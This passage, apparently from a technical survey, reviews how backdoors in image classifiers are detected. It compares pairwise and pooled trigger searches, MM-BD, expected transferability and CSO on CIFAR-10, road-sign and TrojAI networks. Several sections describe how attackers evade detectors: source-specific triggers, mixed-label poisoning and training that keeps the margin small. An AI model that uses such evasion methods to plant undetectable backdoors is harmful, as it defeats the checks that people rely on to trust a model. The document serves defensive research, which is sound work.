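An attacker can also deliberately suppress collateral damage by training the network to ignore the trigger on images from non-source classes. Some of the TrojAI networks contain source-specific attacks of this kind.

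In one such attack on road signs by Tang and colleagues, when pictures contained the trigger, the network assigned 97% of those from the source class to the target class, but only 12.1% of those from other classes. In a pool drawn equally from all 42 possible source classes, the trigger would move about 14% of the pictures to the target class, which is almost no help to a search that has to move 80% or more. Tang and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse fails against such attacks, as do three defences that examine training data or incoming pictures.

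Their own defence, SCAn, splits the network's internal response to a picture into a part that identifies the class and a part that reflects variation such as lighting or pose. It then looks for a class whose responses are better described as a mixture of two groups than as a single group. SCAn requires the pictures the attacker tampered with, so a defender who has only the finished network and clean pictures cannot use it.

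Everyday objects may produce a weaker version of the same effect without any effort by the attacker. If the training data already contain correctly labelled photographs of other dog breeds with tennis balls, the network learns from them that a ball alone does not indicate an Abyssinian. The sunglasses attacks by Wenger and colleagues offer some support for this, since ordinary glasses in the clean pictures made the backdoor more selective. Collateral damage could therefore be smaller for a common object than for an artificial box that appears nowhere else in the data, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

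Source-specific attacks are less of a problem for a pairwise search, because it places its pattern on real pictures of the source class, which already contain the content the trigger depends on. A method that tests the pattern by itself could fail. TABOR, for example, checks whether its patch produces the target label on an otherwise empty picture, and a source-specific trigger might not produce that label there.

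### Why searching pairs can be enough

The defender does not have to identify the whole group of source classes to detect the backdoor. Let S be the group and a_s the trigger's success rate on class s. The highest rate in the group can't be lower than the average:

$$\max_{s \in S} a_s \ \ge\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} a_s$$

Suppose an attack on five source classes succeeds on 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 56% of their pictures, an average of 84%. At least one class must match or exceed the average, and a defender who searches every pair of source and target classes will search the pair with the 99% success rate. To detect an attack on a ten-class network, the defender therefore needs to search only 90 pairs instead of all 5,110 combinations of source classes and a target.

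This argument works only if the attack has a high average success rate. Most attacks in this literature do, but the jeans and other naturally occurring triggers that Wenger and colleagues studied worked on only 58% to 68% of pictures. For an attack that averages 58%, the inequality guarantees only that one pair reaches 58%, which is below every threshold that separated attacked networks from clean ones in the object experiments. The search might still find a pattern that works better than the trigger.

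The search may also fail to find a trigger that works on a pair. The inequality does not establish that the trigger has a small norm or works inside a small square in the corner, and those assumptions are as uncertain for one class as for nine.

The argument also relies on each source being a whole class, which may not hold for networks with broad classes. If a network sorts faces into "staff" and "visitor", an attacker may want a trigger that works for only one particular visitor. The trigger's success rate from "visitor" to "staff" would then be tiny, and neither a pooled nor a pairwise search would detect it. The defender would have to divide the "visitor" class into smaller groups without knowing how to divide it.

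Finally, the attacked pairs have to stand out from the rest. The test for small perturbations sets aside the K−1 most suspicious pairs before it fits its curve to the others, which is enough to cover every attacked pair when an attack has one target class, however many source classes it has. But some attacks have several targets. Xiang and colleagues describe the "all-to-all" attack, in which the same trigger makes the network classify pictures from each class as the next class in the list. A ten-class network then has ten attacked pairs, and one of them remains among the 81 that are supposed to be clean. A single value in 81 probably does little harm. The patch detector avoids the problem because it compares each pair with a fixed threshold. A pooled search would do badly against this attack because each target class has only one source.

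### Fewer pictures and more tests

Searching each pair of source and target classes separately requires K(K−1) searches and leaves few pictures for each one. A defender with eight clean pictures per class has only eight for each pair, while a pooled search in a ten-class network can use 72 from the nine non-target classes. With only eight pictures, a small pattern can make even a clean network assign most of them to the target class.

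In the *L-RED* experiments, Xiang and colleagues gave each method eight pictures per class. This disadvantage could then outweigh the benefit of assuming nothing about the source classes. Each entry is the number of attacks detected out of ten.

| Source classes | Faint pattern: pairwise | Faint pattern: pooled | Small square: pairwise | Small square: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
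| 3 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

When every class was a source, the pooled search found all 20 attacks and the pairwise search found 10. With 100 pictures per class, as in the comparison of the four groups, the pairwise search did at least as well as the pooled search when there were nine source classes and far better when there was one. The better choice therefore depends on how many clean pictures the defender has and what the defender believes about the attacker.

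*L-RED* makes this choice less important because its weights let it use the whole pool without treating every class as a source, but the team has tested it only on imperceptible triggers.

More tests also raise the chance of a false alarm. The test for small perturbations corrects for the number of pairs, but the fixed threshold of the patch detector does not. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the chance that a single clean pair exceeds the threshold must be below about 1 in 600 for the six breeds and about 1 in 190,000 for CIFAR-100, if the pairs are independent. The clean CIFAR-100 network stayed below the threshold, but one network is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

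Having more classes does not necessarily make detection harder overall. Reese and colleagues report that in one of TrojAI's object-detection rounds, the better detectors averaged 83% accuracy on networks with at least six classes and 73% on networks with fewer. The task and methods were different, so this is only weak evidence.

### Object triggers with one source class and with nine

Xiang and colleagues designed the patch detector for any number of source classes and tested it at the two extremes. They ran nine attacks with a single source class and repeated three of them with every class except the target as a source. The repeated attacks used 20 poisoned pictures per source class, 180 in total, compared with 150 in the single-source versions.

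| Trigger | Target | Success, one source | Success, nine sources | Clean accuracy, one source | Clean accuracy, nine sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | dog | 99.3% | 98.0% | 87.0% | 87.4% |
| Butterfly | horse | 98.0% | 95.3% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| Rainbow | bird | 96.4% | 98.7% | 86.8% | 87.0% |

With the same detector settings, all three networks had a much higher MAMF than the clean networks from the earlier experiments. This supports the claim that the method can be used without knowing the number of source classes. However, the experiment adds only three attacked networks, all on CIFAR-10, and no clean ones.

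The paper does not describe running Neural Cleanse on these three networks, which would have been a useful check because they meet the method's assumption about source classes. If Neural Cleanse had detected them, the source classes would clearly explain most of its failures on the single-source versions; otherwise, the objects themselves would also be a problem, as they may have been in the experiments with worn objects.

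The paper reports no results for the patch detector with two to eight source classes. The argument about averages gives good reason to expect the detector to succeed there too, provided the attack works well on at least one class. Twenty poisoned pictures per class were enough to attack nine classes at once, and an attacker with 150 pictures and five source classes would have 30 per class.

### What an alarm says about the sources

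If a pairwise detector reports chihuahua as the source class and Abyssinian as the target, it is unsafe to conclude that only chihuahuas are at risk, because the trigger may also work on classes the attacker did not choose (collateral damage). In two of the 25 single-source chessboard networks, the standard pairwise search by Xiang and colleagues found the right target but a source class the attacker had not chosen. In every such mistake by the five versions of their search, the real trigger moved more than 88.4% of the pictures from the reported source class to the target, so the search had still found a working backdoor.

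The reverse error is also possible, because several suspicious pairs with the same target may mean either that the attacker used several source classes or that one source class caused a lot of collateral damage. Xiang and colleagues therefore report only the most suspicious pair. They expect that the other high-ranking pairs could identify further sources if the attack affected only the chosen classes.

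In extreme cases no detector could do better, because an attacker using one source class and another using all nine might produce networks that respond to the trigger in the same way. The two cases would then differ only in their training data, which the defender does not have. In milder cases, the rates at which pictures with the trigger are assigned to the target offer a clue. The road-sign networks of Tang and colleagues assigned over 98% of the source pictures with the box to the target, which was well above the rate across all classes when there were few sources. But the defender has only an estimate of the trigger, fitted to one class, and this estimate may work less well on other sources than the real trigger does.

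For most users, the classes the backdoor can affect matter more than the classes the attacker intended. A defender can paste the recovered pattern into clean pictures of every other class and count how many in each class the model then labels as the target. A high count means the class is at risk, whether or not the attacker chose it. A low count is weaker evidence of safety, because the pattern may lack the part of the trigger that matters for that class. It is therefore safer to distrust the target label on every picture, not only on pictures of the named source class.

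### One, two or all source classes in TrojAI

The third image round of the TrojAI programme partly covered the cases between one source class and all of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, report that its networks had 5 to 25 classes, with one target class and one, two or all of the other classes as sources. Half of the poisoned networks had polygon triggers and half had photo filters.

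The method tests one source class at a time without fixing the target. It pastes squares of several sizes onto clean pictures of that class, in a few positions and a randomly chosen colour, and runs the network. If enough of the squares produce a confident wrong answer, the method flags the network. If no class produces a strong response, it tries another colour, up to a total of four. For K classes, this takes K rounds of testing instead of K(K−1), because the network's output reveals the target class. The method needs no gradients, but it works only on triggers that a plain square can imitate. A single random colour exposed about 54% of the poisoned networks, but that rate would be optimistic for an object with a complex pattern, such as a butterfly.

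The method's ROC-AUC was 0.90 on 288 networks that the team had not used to develop it, compared with 0.91 for ABS, an earlier detector that uses the network's internals. On a separate set of 75 networks with polygon triggers and 75 clean ones, the method's ROC-AUC was 0.95.

These scores combine attacks with different numbers of source classes, so they could hide poor performance on one group. When every group of attacked networks is compared with the same clean networks, the overall ROC-AUC is the average of the groups' ROC-AUCs, weighted by group size. With three equally large groups, a detector could score 1.0 on two and 0.70 on the third and still reach 0.90 overall.

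Zhang and colleagues also write that Neural Cleanse does not work at all in this setting, but they give no score for it. They attribute the failure to its search for a minimal trigger in a fixed location, which is doubtful because its mask can move. The source classes may be part of the reason, because in a network with 25 classes, a trigger tied to one source class moves at most 4% of a pool to the target class, and one tied to two moves about 8%.

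### An experiment for the cases in between

A direct test would use one data set and vary only the number of source classes. It could use CIFAR-10 with the bug, butterfly and rainbow triggers placed at random, and train 25 attacked networks for each number of source classes from one to nine. The source classes should be drawn at random for each network, because a group of similar classes may behave differently from a mixed one. The total number of poisoned images should stay the same.

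They should then repeat the series with source-specific triggers, to separate the number of classes the attacker chose from the number the trigger affects. This works only with one to eight source classes, because with nine there are no other classes that the trigger should leave unaffected. The two series together need 425 attacked networks. Adding 75 clean networks would let them set the threshold on some and measure false alarms on the rest.

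At the speeds estimated for this data set, training all 500 networks and searching them with the patch detector would take about seven weeks on one machine, or five days on ten. The experimenters should also run a pooled search on every network and record the trigger's success rate on each class.

If the argument for pairs is right, the patch detector's results should hardly depend on the number of source classes. The pooled search should improve as the trigger affects more of the pool. With source-specific triggers and a required share of 80%, it should need about eight source classes to do well. With 25 networks at each step, a detector that missed none would probably have a true miss rate below about 11%. If the patch detector did worse with four or five source classes than with one or nine, the success rates on individual classes would show whether the attack had become uneven or the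 search had failed to find a working trigger.

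## Detectors that make no assumption about the trigger's form

Most of the searches described so far require the defender to guess how the attacker put the trigger into the picture. Running two of them in parallel still misses some triggers, such as those that warp the picture. Some later methods look instead for an effect that any trigger should have on the network. If these methods work, it no longer matters to the defender whether a trigger is visible or imperceptible.

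### The largest margin of each class

A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. It predicts the class with the highest logit. A class's margin is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) propose measuring the largest margin each class can reach on any input image, even a meaningless one. They expect this value to be much larger for a backdoor's target class than for the other classes.

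1. Fill a picture with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Use the weights to compute how each pixel affects the margin of class c, and move all pixels a small step in the direction that raises it. Set any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit.
3. Repeat until the margin hardly grows any more.
4. Start again from new random pictures, 30 in all, and keep the largest margin.
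5. Do the same for every other class.

With g_c(x) as the logit of class c for picture x, the result for each class is

$$r_c = \max_{x}\Big[g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x)\Big]$$

The defender then sets aside the largest of the K values, r_max, and fits a Gamma curve to the others, much as in the test for small perturbations. If H(r) is the probability that a value from this curve is at most r, the p-value is

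$$p = 1 - H(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

The defender raises an alarm if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, H(r_max) must be above about 0.994 for this to happen. The class with the largest margin is the suspected target.

The search starts from noise, so the defender needs no clean pictures. It also involves no source class, so the defender doesn't have to search through pairs of classes. A CIFAR-10 network took 27 seconds on average, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse. But the defender has only nine values to fit the curve to when there are ten classes, and only five for the six pet breeds. An alarm also doesn't identify the source classes.

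### Why a backdoor should widen the margin

Wang and colleagues argue that the network overfits to the trigger because every poisoned picture contains the same one, whereas pictures of birds, for example, show different species from different angles. The trigger also has to outweigh the features of the source class. They argue that this overfitting raises the target's logit and lowers all the others. They saw both effects in a network with a one-pixel trigger and "deer" as the target. When they maximised the logit for deer alone, the other logits fell well below their values in a clean network.

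A simple linear model makes the argument more exact. Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, g_c(x) = w_c · x, and the model classifies every training picture correctly with a margin of at least τ. Let x be a clean picture of source class s, and x + v the poisoned version with label t. Then

$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x \ge \tau, \qquad (w_t - w_s)\cdot (x+v) \ge \tau$$

and adding the two inequalities gives

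$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau$$

The trigger alone gives the target class a lead of at least 2τ over the source class, twice the lead that the model guarantees for an ordinary training picture. But this is only a lower bound, and a clean class may also have a margin above 2τ. The bound also compares the target only with the source, so if there is just one source class, a third class could have a high logit for v and keep the margin small.

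The derivation is even weaker for a tennis ball, because the change a pasted ball makes to a picture depends on what it covers. The inequality therefore gives no direct bound for a picture of the ball alone. The argument about repetition still applies, since the same ball appears in every poisoned picture.

### Accuracy by trigger type and number of source classes

The main experiment used 30 CIFAR-10 networks for each of five triggers, with either one or nine source classes. The table gives the percentage of networks for which each detector raised an alarm and named the right target. The last column gives the results of the search for small perturbations, run on every class pair.

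| Trigger | Source classes | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse | Small perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 1 | 87 | 67 | 100 |
| Faint chessboard | 9 | 90 | 100 | 97 |
| One brightened pixel | 1 | 83 | 57 | 93 |
| One brightened pixel | 9 | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Patch of noise | 1 | 90 | 93 | 23 |
| Patch of noise | 9 | 100 | 97 | 13 |
| Patch of one colour | 1 | 77 | 90 | 17 |
| Patch of one colour | 9 | 100 | 77 | 23 |
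| Faintly blended patch | 1 | 87 | 37 | 47 |
| Faintly blended patch | 9 | 100 | 33 | 63 |
| Clean networks wrongly flagged | – | 13 | 43 | 23 |

Of the three, only MM-BD did well on every trigger. The perturbation search detected at most 23% of the attacks with solid patches, although each patch covered just 3 by 3 pixels. This is consistent with its earlier failure on a replaced patch.

On average, MM-BD found 85% of the attacks with one source class and 98% of those with nine. The detection rate was higher with nine source classes for all five triggers, as one would expect if a third class can limit the margin.

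The false-alarm rate of 13% is well above the nominal 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having only nine values for the curve. In a slightly different count, lowering the threshold for p from 0.05 to 0.005 reduced false alarms from 11.3% to zero, but also reduced detection from 91.3% to 82.3%. False alarms were usually rarer with more classes. The method flagged none of 30 clean networks for CIFAR-100 and none of ten for TinyImageNet, but 10% of the clean road-sign networks.

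MM-BD was also tested on two attacks that fit neither the formula for adding a trigger nor the one for replacing pixels with a fixed picture. WaNet warps the image slightly, and MM-BD detected all ten networks attacked this way. The input-aware attack generates a different trigger for every image, and MM-BD detected eight of ten networks. The second result gives some reason for optimism about detecting backdoors triggered by photographed objects, which also look different from image to image.

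The margin depends on how strongly the network has learned the trigger. In an attack that poisons only pictures of the target class and leaves their labels correct, MM-BD detected one network of ten when the trigger worked on 11% of test pictures, and all ten when it worked on 94%. An attacker who controls the training can also keep the margin small. One network trained this way had an attack success rate of 96% and a p-value of 0.34. A single pass of this training took 642 minutes, while ordinary training took 35 minutes in total. An attacker who only contributes pictures cannot use this method.

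If every class is a target, the outlier test has no clean margins to use as a baseline, so the defender would need a threshold from other networks.

### A threshold that does not depend on other classes

Xiang and colleagues introduced expected transferability for networks with as few as two classes. The method does not compare classes with each other. The defender finds the smallest pattern that changes each picture's label, and raises an alarm if, on average, such a pattern also changes the labels of more than half of the other pictures in the same class.

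The threshold of one half comes from considering two random pictures, X and Y, together. Either each picture's pattern works on the other (probability P_both), or neither does (P_none), or only one of the two does. Since X and Y are interchangeable, the one-way cases divide evenly between the two directions. The expected transferability is therefore

$$\mathrm{ET} = P_{\mathrm{both}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - P_{\mathrm{both}} - P_{\mathrm{none}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\mathrm{both}} - P_{\mathrm{none}})$$

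If both patterns transfer in 10% of pairs and neither does in 70%, ET is 0.2. ET exceeds 0.5 exactly when pairs in which both patterns transfer outnumber pairs in which neither does.

In a clean network, the smallest change that fools the classifier on one picture usually depends on details of that picture. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 50 pairs of pictures from each of six clean networks. For most pairs, the smallest pattern that changed both labels had a larger norm than the smallest pattern for either picture alone, so neither picture's own pattern was likely to work on the other. In an attacked network, the trigger works on both pictures. If the trigger works on every picture and its norm is no greater than the search's margin of error, ET is exactly 1.

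This argument applies less clearly to a tennis ball. The search looks for the smallest patch that changes the label of a single chihuahua image, which may be a few adversarial pixels rather than any part of the ball, and such a patch might not transfer to other images. Repeating the search from random starts gives it more chances to find the ball but doesn't guarantee that it will. Expected transferability also needs separate searches for additive triggers and patches, so it replaces the comparison of sizes but still distinguishes between trigger types.

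The threshold is one half for every class and every data set, so the defender can judge each class on its own. Detection therefore needs only two classes, and both can be targets.

The method also extends to more classes. For each of three data sets, Xiang and colleagues trained three networks, with one, two and three simultaneous attacks respectively. All the attacks used added patterns. The highest ET of any class was between 0.65 and 0.99 in the nine attacked networks and at most 0.27 in the three clean ones. The defender had three clean pictures per class, or one per class for CIFAR-100.

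In this extension, the defender pools the pictures of all classes except the suspected target, so not knowing the source classes is again a problem. If a trigger works on only m of the nine pooled classes, it can transfer only between two pictures from those m classes. If every class has the same number of pictures, these pairs make up about (m/9)² of the total, or 44% for six source classes and 60% for seven. Without collateral damage, the threshold would therefore miss an attack with six or fewer source classes. Computing ET for each class pair would avoid this but would require K(K−1) searches.

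*Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe* uses a single procedure to detect both faint and solid triggers. The defender first makes faint changes to whole clean pictures and checks whether the resulting errors concentrate on one class. If they do not, the defender repeatedly halves the region being changed, keeping the pixels to which the network is most sensitive, and allows stronger changes there. The procedure ends when the region covers less than 3% of the picture. Across six attacks, it detected an average of 86% of attacked networks on CIFAR-10, 92% on road signs and 69% on TinyImageNet, about 12 to 15 points more than Neural Cleanse. However, the alarm threshold was 3.5, 6.5 and 10 on the three data sets, so it needs tuning for each.

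### Alarms without an attacker

All these detectors treat an extreme result as a sign of poisoning, but even without poisoning, a class can have a large margin, or a small patch can be enough to change the prediction. This can happen, for example, when two classes look alike, as cats and dogs do.

For their norm-based detector, Xiang and colleagues proposed a correction for some pairs of easily confused classes. Such a correction could be based on the classifier's errors on clean pictures. If the classifier often labels cats as dogs without any added pattern, a small pattern that changes the label from cat to dog is weaker evidence of a backdoor. But attackers also choose similar classes, so the correction could make the detector miss the object attacks from cat to dog and from 3 to 8.

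Similar classes, by contrast, keep margins small. In a clean TinyImageNet network, a picture that maximised the logit for "plunger" had a similarly high logit for "drumstick". Many classes had a similar class and therefore a small margin, so the few without one looked like outliers. Wang and colleagues therefore maximise the margin directly. The search can then use features that plungers have and drumsticks lack, and most classes in that network reached fairly large margins.

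Some classes have unusually strong intrinsic features, which are real features of the class that raise its score without any backdoor. If nearly every picture of a class has the same distinctive feature, the network can overfit to it just as it would to a trigger. Wang and colleagues call this an "intrinsic" backdoor and consider ruling it out an open problem. They suspect it explains their results on point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. MM-BD wrongly flagged two of ten clean point-cloud networks and missed three of ten attacked ones.

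A clean class with a large margin can thus hide a backdoor as well as cause a false alarm, because the target class is no longer an outlier when another class has a similar margin. A network can also become overconfident about a class that has more training pictures than the others. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but gave false alarms when the imbalance was severe. However, the extra pictures that poisoning adds to the target class do not explain MM-BD's detections, because the p-value was still 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ when every class in a poisoned training set had 4,000 pictures.

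Reese and colleagues use the term "natural" Trojans for weaknesses involving features that are not part of the class, such as the grass behind cows. The final report on TrojAI has a section on finding candidates for such weaknesses and probing them with patches. If adding a patch of grass makes a classifier label a horse as a cow, the fault is worth repairing whoever caused it, and Reese and colleagues note that some of the programme's methods can help to find such faults. The fault is poor evidence against the supplier, however, because its origin could not be determined from the weights alone. An attacker who relabelled photographs of horses on grass as cows might produce much the same network as one in which the fault arose naturally.

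### Suppressing the features of the class

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses the problem of strong intrinsic features. Every class's result depends on its intrinsic features, but the target's also depends on the trigger. If the defender can suppress the contribution of the intrinsic features, the target should stand out.

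In an invented example, an ordinary clean class has a margin of 40, a clean class with strong features has 60, and the target class has 65, of which 35 comes from intrinsic features and 30 from the trigger. The target's margin is not an outlier. If the defender suppresses nine tenths of the intrinsic contribution in every class, the margins become 4, 6 and 33.5, making the target an outlier.

In a linear model, the suppression can be complete. Suppose each clean class's weight vector is a sum of its training images, each multiplied by a positive factor, and the target class's weight vector also includes a poisoned image b multiplied by α. For each class, the defender searches for the input of length 1 that maximises the logit, among inputs perpendicular to all of that class's clean training images. Every clean class then scores zero, and the target class scores the length of the component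 of αb perpendicular to its clean images.

This is an idealisation for two reasons. The usual multi-class perceptron also subtracts a misclassified picture from the weights of the wrongly chosen class, so clean classes would not fall exactly to zero. CIFAR-10 also has 5,000 training pictures per class but only 3,072 values per picture, so the pictures would normally leave no perpendicular direction for the trigger.

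The practical method, CSO for short, works with the network's internal features and only needs about ten clean pictures per class. The defender splits the network after its last convolutional layer. For each class k, a mask v_k gives every internal feature a value between 0 and 1. The defender adjusts the mask until the features it keeps lead the rest of the network to class k and the features it removes do not:

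$$\min_{v_k} \sum_{x \in D_k}\Big[\ell\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot v_k),\,k\big) - \ell\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot(1-v_k)),\,k\big)\Big]$$

S_a is the part of the network before the split, S_b the part after it, D_k the clean pictures of the class and ℓ the cross-entropy loss. With the mask for a suspected target t, the defender can measure how much a candidate picture z resembles the intrinsic features of that class:

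$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x \in D_t} \max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(S_a(z),\ v_t \odot S_a(x)\big)\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 if two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The formula ignores negative values, so the defender gains nothing by making z the opposite of the class. Without this rule, detection of one patch attack fell from 96% to 70%.

The defender adds this measure, multiplied by a weight λ, to whatever the detector already minimises. For MM-BD the new objective is

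$$-\Big[g_t(z) - \max_{k\neq t} g_k(z)\Big] + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

For Neural Cleanse, z is a clean picture with the candidate patch, and for the perturbation search it is a clean picture with the added pattern. Each detector still bases its decision on the same quantity (margin, mask size or norm). In the rainbow attack, a patch showing a bird's head would now be penalized, while a patch showing a piece of rainbow should be penalized less.

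### Gains at low poisoning rates

Yang and colleagues tested CSO on deliberately difficult attacks, which used about the fewest poisoned pictures that still gave a high success rate. They trained ten networks per attack and ran each detector five times on each network. The table shows the average detection rate, in per cent, over the seven to eleven attacks in each group.

| Data set and sources | Neural Cleanse | with CSO | Small perturbations | with CSO | MM-BD | with CSO |
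|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all | 55 | 69 | 45 | 56 | 72 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10, one | 43 | 59 | 56 | 63 | 27 | 70 |
| Road signs, all | 64 | 73 | 60 | 70 | 64 | 83 |
| Road signs, seven | 50 | 65 | 32 | 49 | 46 | 79 |
| TinyImageNet, all | 58 | 64 | 43 | 61 | 69 | 82 |
| TinyImageNet, seven | 64 | 74 | 56 | 69 | 45 | 75 |

MM-BD improved the most. Its false alarm rate also fell, from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10, from 24% to 14% on road signs, and from 22% to 12% on TinyImageNet. Neural Cleanse still wrongly flagged 72% of the clean TinyImageNet networks, down from 90%.

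Half of the attacks with seven sources, and four of the eleven with one, are "mixed-label" attacks, which use correctly labelled pictures with the trigger to tie it to its source classes, as some TrojAI attacks do. For the noise patch on CIFAR-10, this reduced collateral damage from 54% to 25%. These are the individual results for some of the attacks with one source class:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | with CSO | Small perturbations | with CSO | MM-BD | with CSO |
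|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of noise | 94 | 90 | 10 | 12 | 66 | 96 |
| Patch of noise, mixed labels | 48 | 66 | 12 | 16 | 40 | 70 |
| One pixel | 78 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| One pixel, mixed labels | 10 | 38 | 84 | 92 | 20 | 94 |
| Chessboard | 70 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 32 | 78 |
| Chessboard, mixed labels | 42 | 54 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 66 |
| Bent image (WaNet) | 0 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

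Mixed labels greatly reduce MM-BD's detection rate, although it assumes nothing about the source classes. This is likely because the trigger alone no longer makes the classifier predict the target class, so a search that starts from noise must also produce some features of the source class. Adding CSO recovers much of the loss, but less as the attacker adds more correctly labelled pictures. With three correctly labelled pictures for every mislabelled one, MM-BD with CSO detected 46% of the noise-patch attacks.

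CSO does not correct a wrong assumption about how the attacker embeds the trigger. The perturbation search remained almost useless against the patch with one source class, though CSO raised its detection rate from zero to 54% with nine source classes. CSO also helps less against stronger attacks. When the attacker poisoned 10% of the training set, MM-BD already found 98% of the WaNet attacks on all classes, and CSO made no improvement. On three other attacks at that poisoning rate, CSO added 8 to 22 points.

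The clean pictures determine which features the defender suppresses. If all ten cows stand on grass, the mask will probably treat grass as part of the class, and a natural Trojan may go undetected. If they stand on a beach, grass may remain and look like a trigger. An attacker could also choose an object that resembles the target class. Yang and colleagues tested this by blending random pieces of a dog's face into other pictures, with "dog" as the target. MM-BD with CSO still found every attack at moderate strengths and 90% when the blended patch was 80% dog. Even at 80%, the trigger's features overlapped less with those of the class than the features of clean dog pictures did with one another.

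### What a test on objects would need

None of these methods was tested on scene-plausible objects in the paper that introduced it. Wang and colleagues mention such triggers but use small patches and faint patterns in their main experiments. Xiang and colleagues tested expected transferability on patches in fixed places. The visible triggers used to test the adaptive probe were white squares and a cartoon figure blended into the picture. CSO's tests came closest, using the pieces of a dog's face and Refool, an attack that imitates reflections. On Refool, CSO raised MM-BD's detection rate from 76% to 94%. A reflection can look natural, but it is semi-transparent and has no clear outline, unlike a ball on the grass.

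MM-BD could plausibly detect object triggers. If the network responds to a tennis ball anywhere in a picture, the search can draw several balls, or several useful pieces of one, and may reach an even larger margin. But the method also depends on the network overfitting to a repeated pattern, and an object that varies in position, size and lighting is less repetitive than a fixed patch. The number of poisoned pictures matters too. MM-BD detected 90% of the one-source noise patches when Wang and colleagues used 500 poisoned pictures, and 66% when Yang and colleagues used 50. The object attacks on the same data set used 150.

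A fair comparison with the patch detector, which looks for high misclassification on small squares, would test all the methods on the same networks. It should start with the nine original object attacks, using the same numbers of poisoned pictures. It should then add mixed-label versions, which test the weak point of MM-BD, and objects in fixed positions, which test that of the patch detector. It should also include small patches, for which results are known for MM-BD but not for the patch detector.

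The clean networks should be chosen as carefully as the attacked ones. Some should have similar classes, some a class with one very distinctive feature, and some a known shortcut, such as recognizing cows by the grass behind them. Otherwise the experimenters could not tell which kind of false alarm each detector produces. They would have to set the patch detector's threshold on separate networks, but MM-BD can keep its threshold of 0.05.

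On CIFAR-10, the patch detector used 200 clean pictures per class, CSO used ten and MM-BD used none, so the comparison should include runs where the patch detector and CSO use the same number. The experimenters could also add the CSO penalty to the patch detector, so that it looks for a pattern in the square that causes misclassification without resembling the target class. This might lower the scores of clean networks, which tend to rise when small squares have room for real features.

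Ten or even thirty networks per attack would be too few to distinguish two detectors with similar detection rates. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 90% from one of 80%, the experimenters would need about 200 attacked networks for each detector, or fewer if both detectors inspect the same networks.
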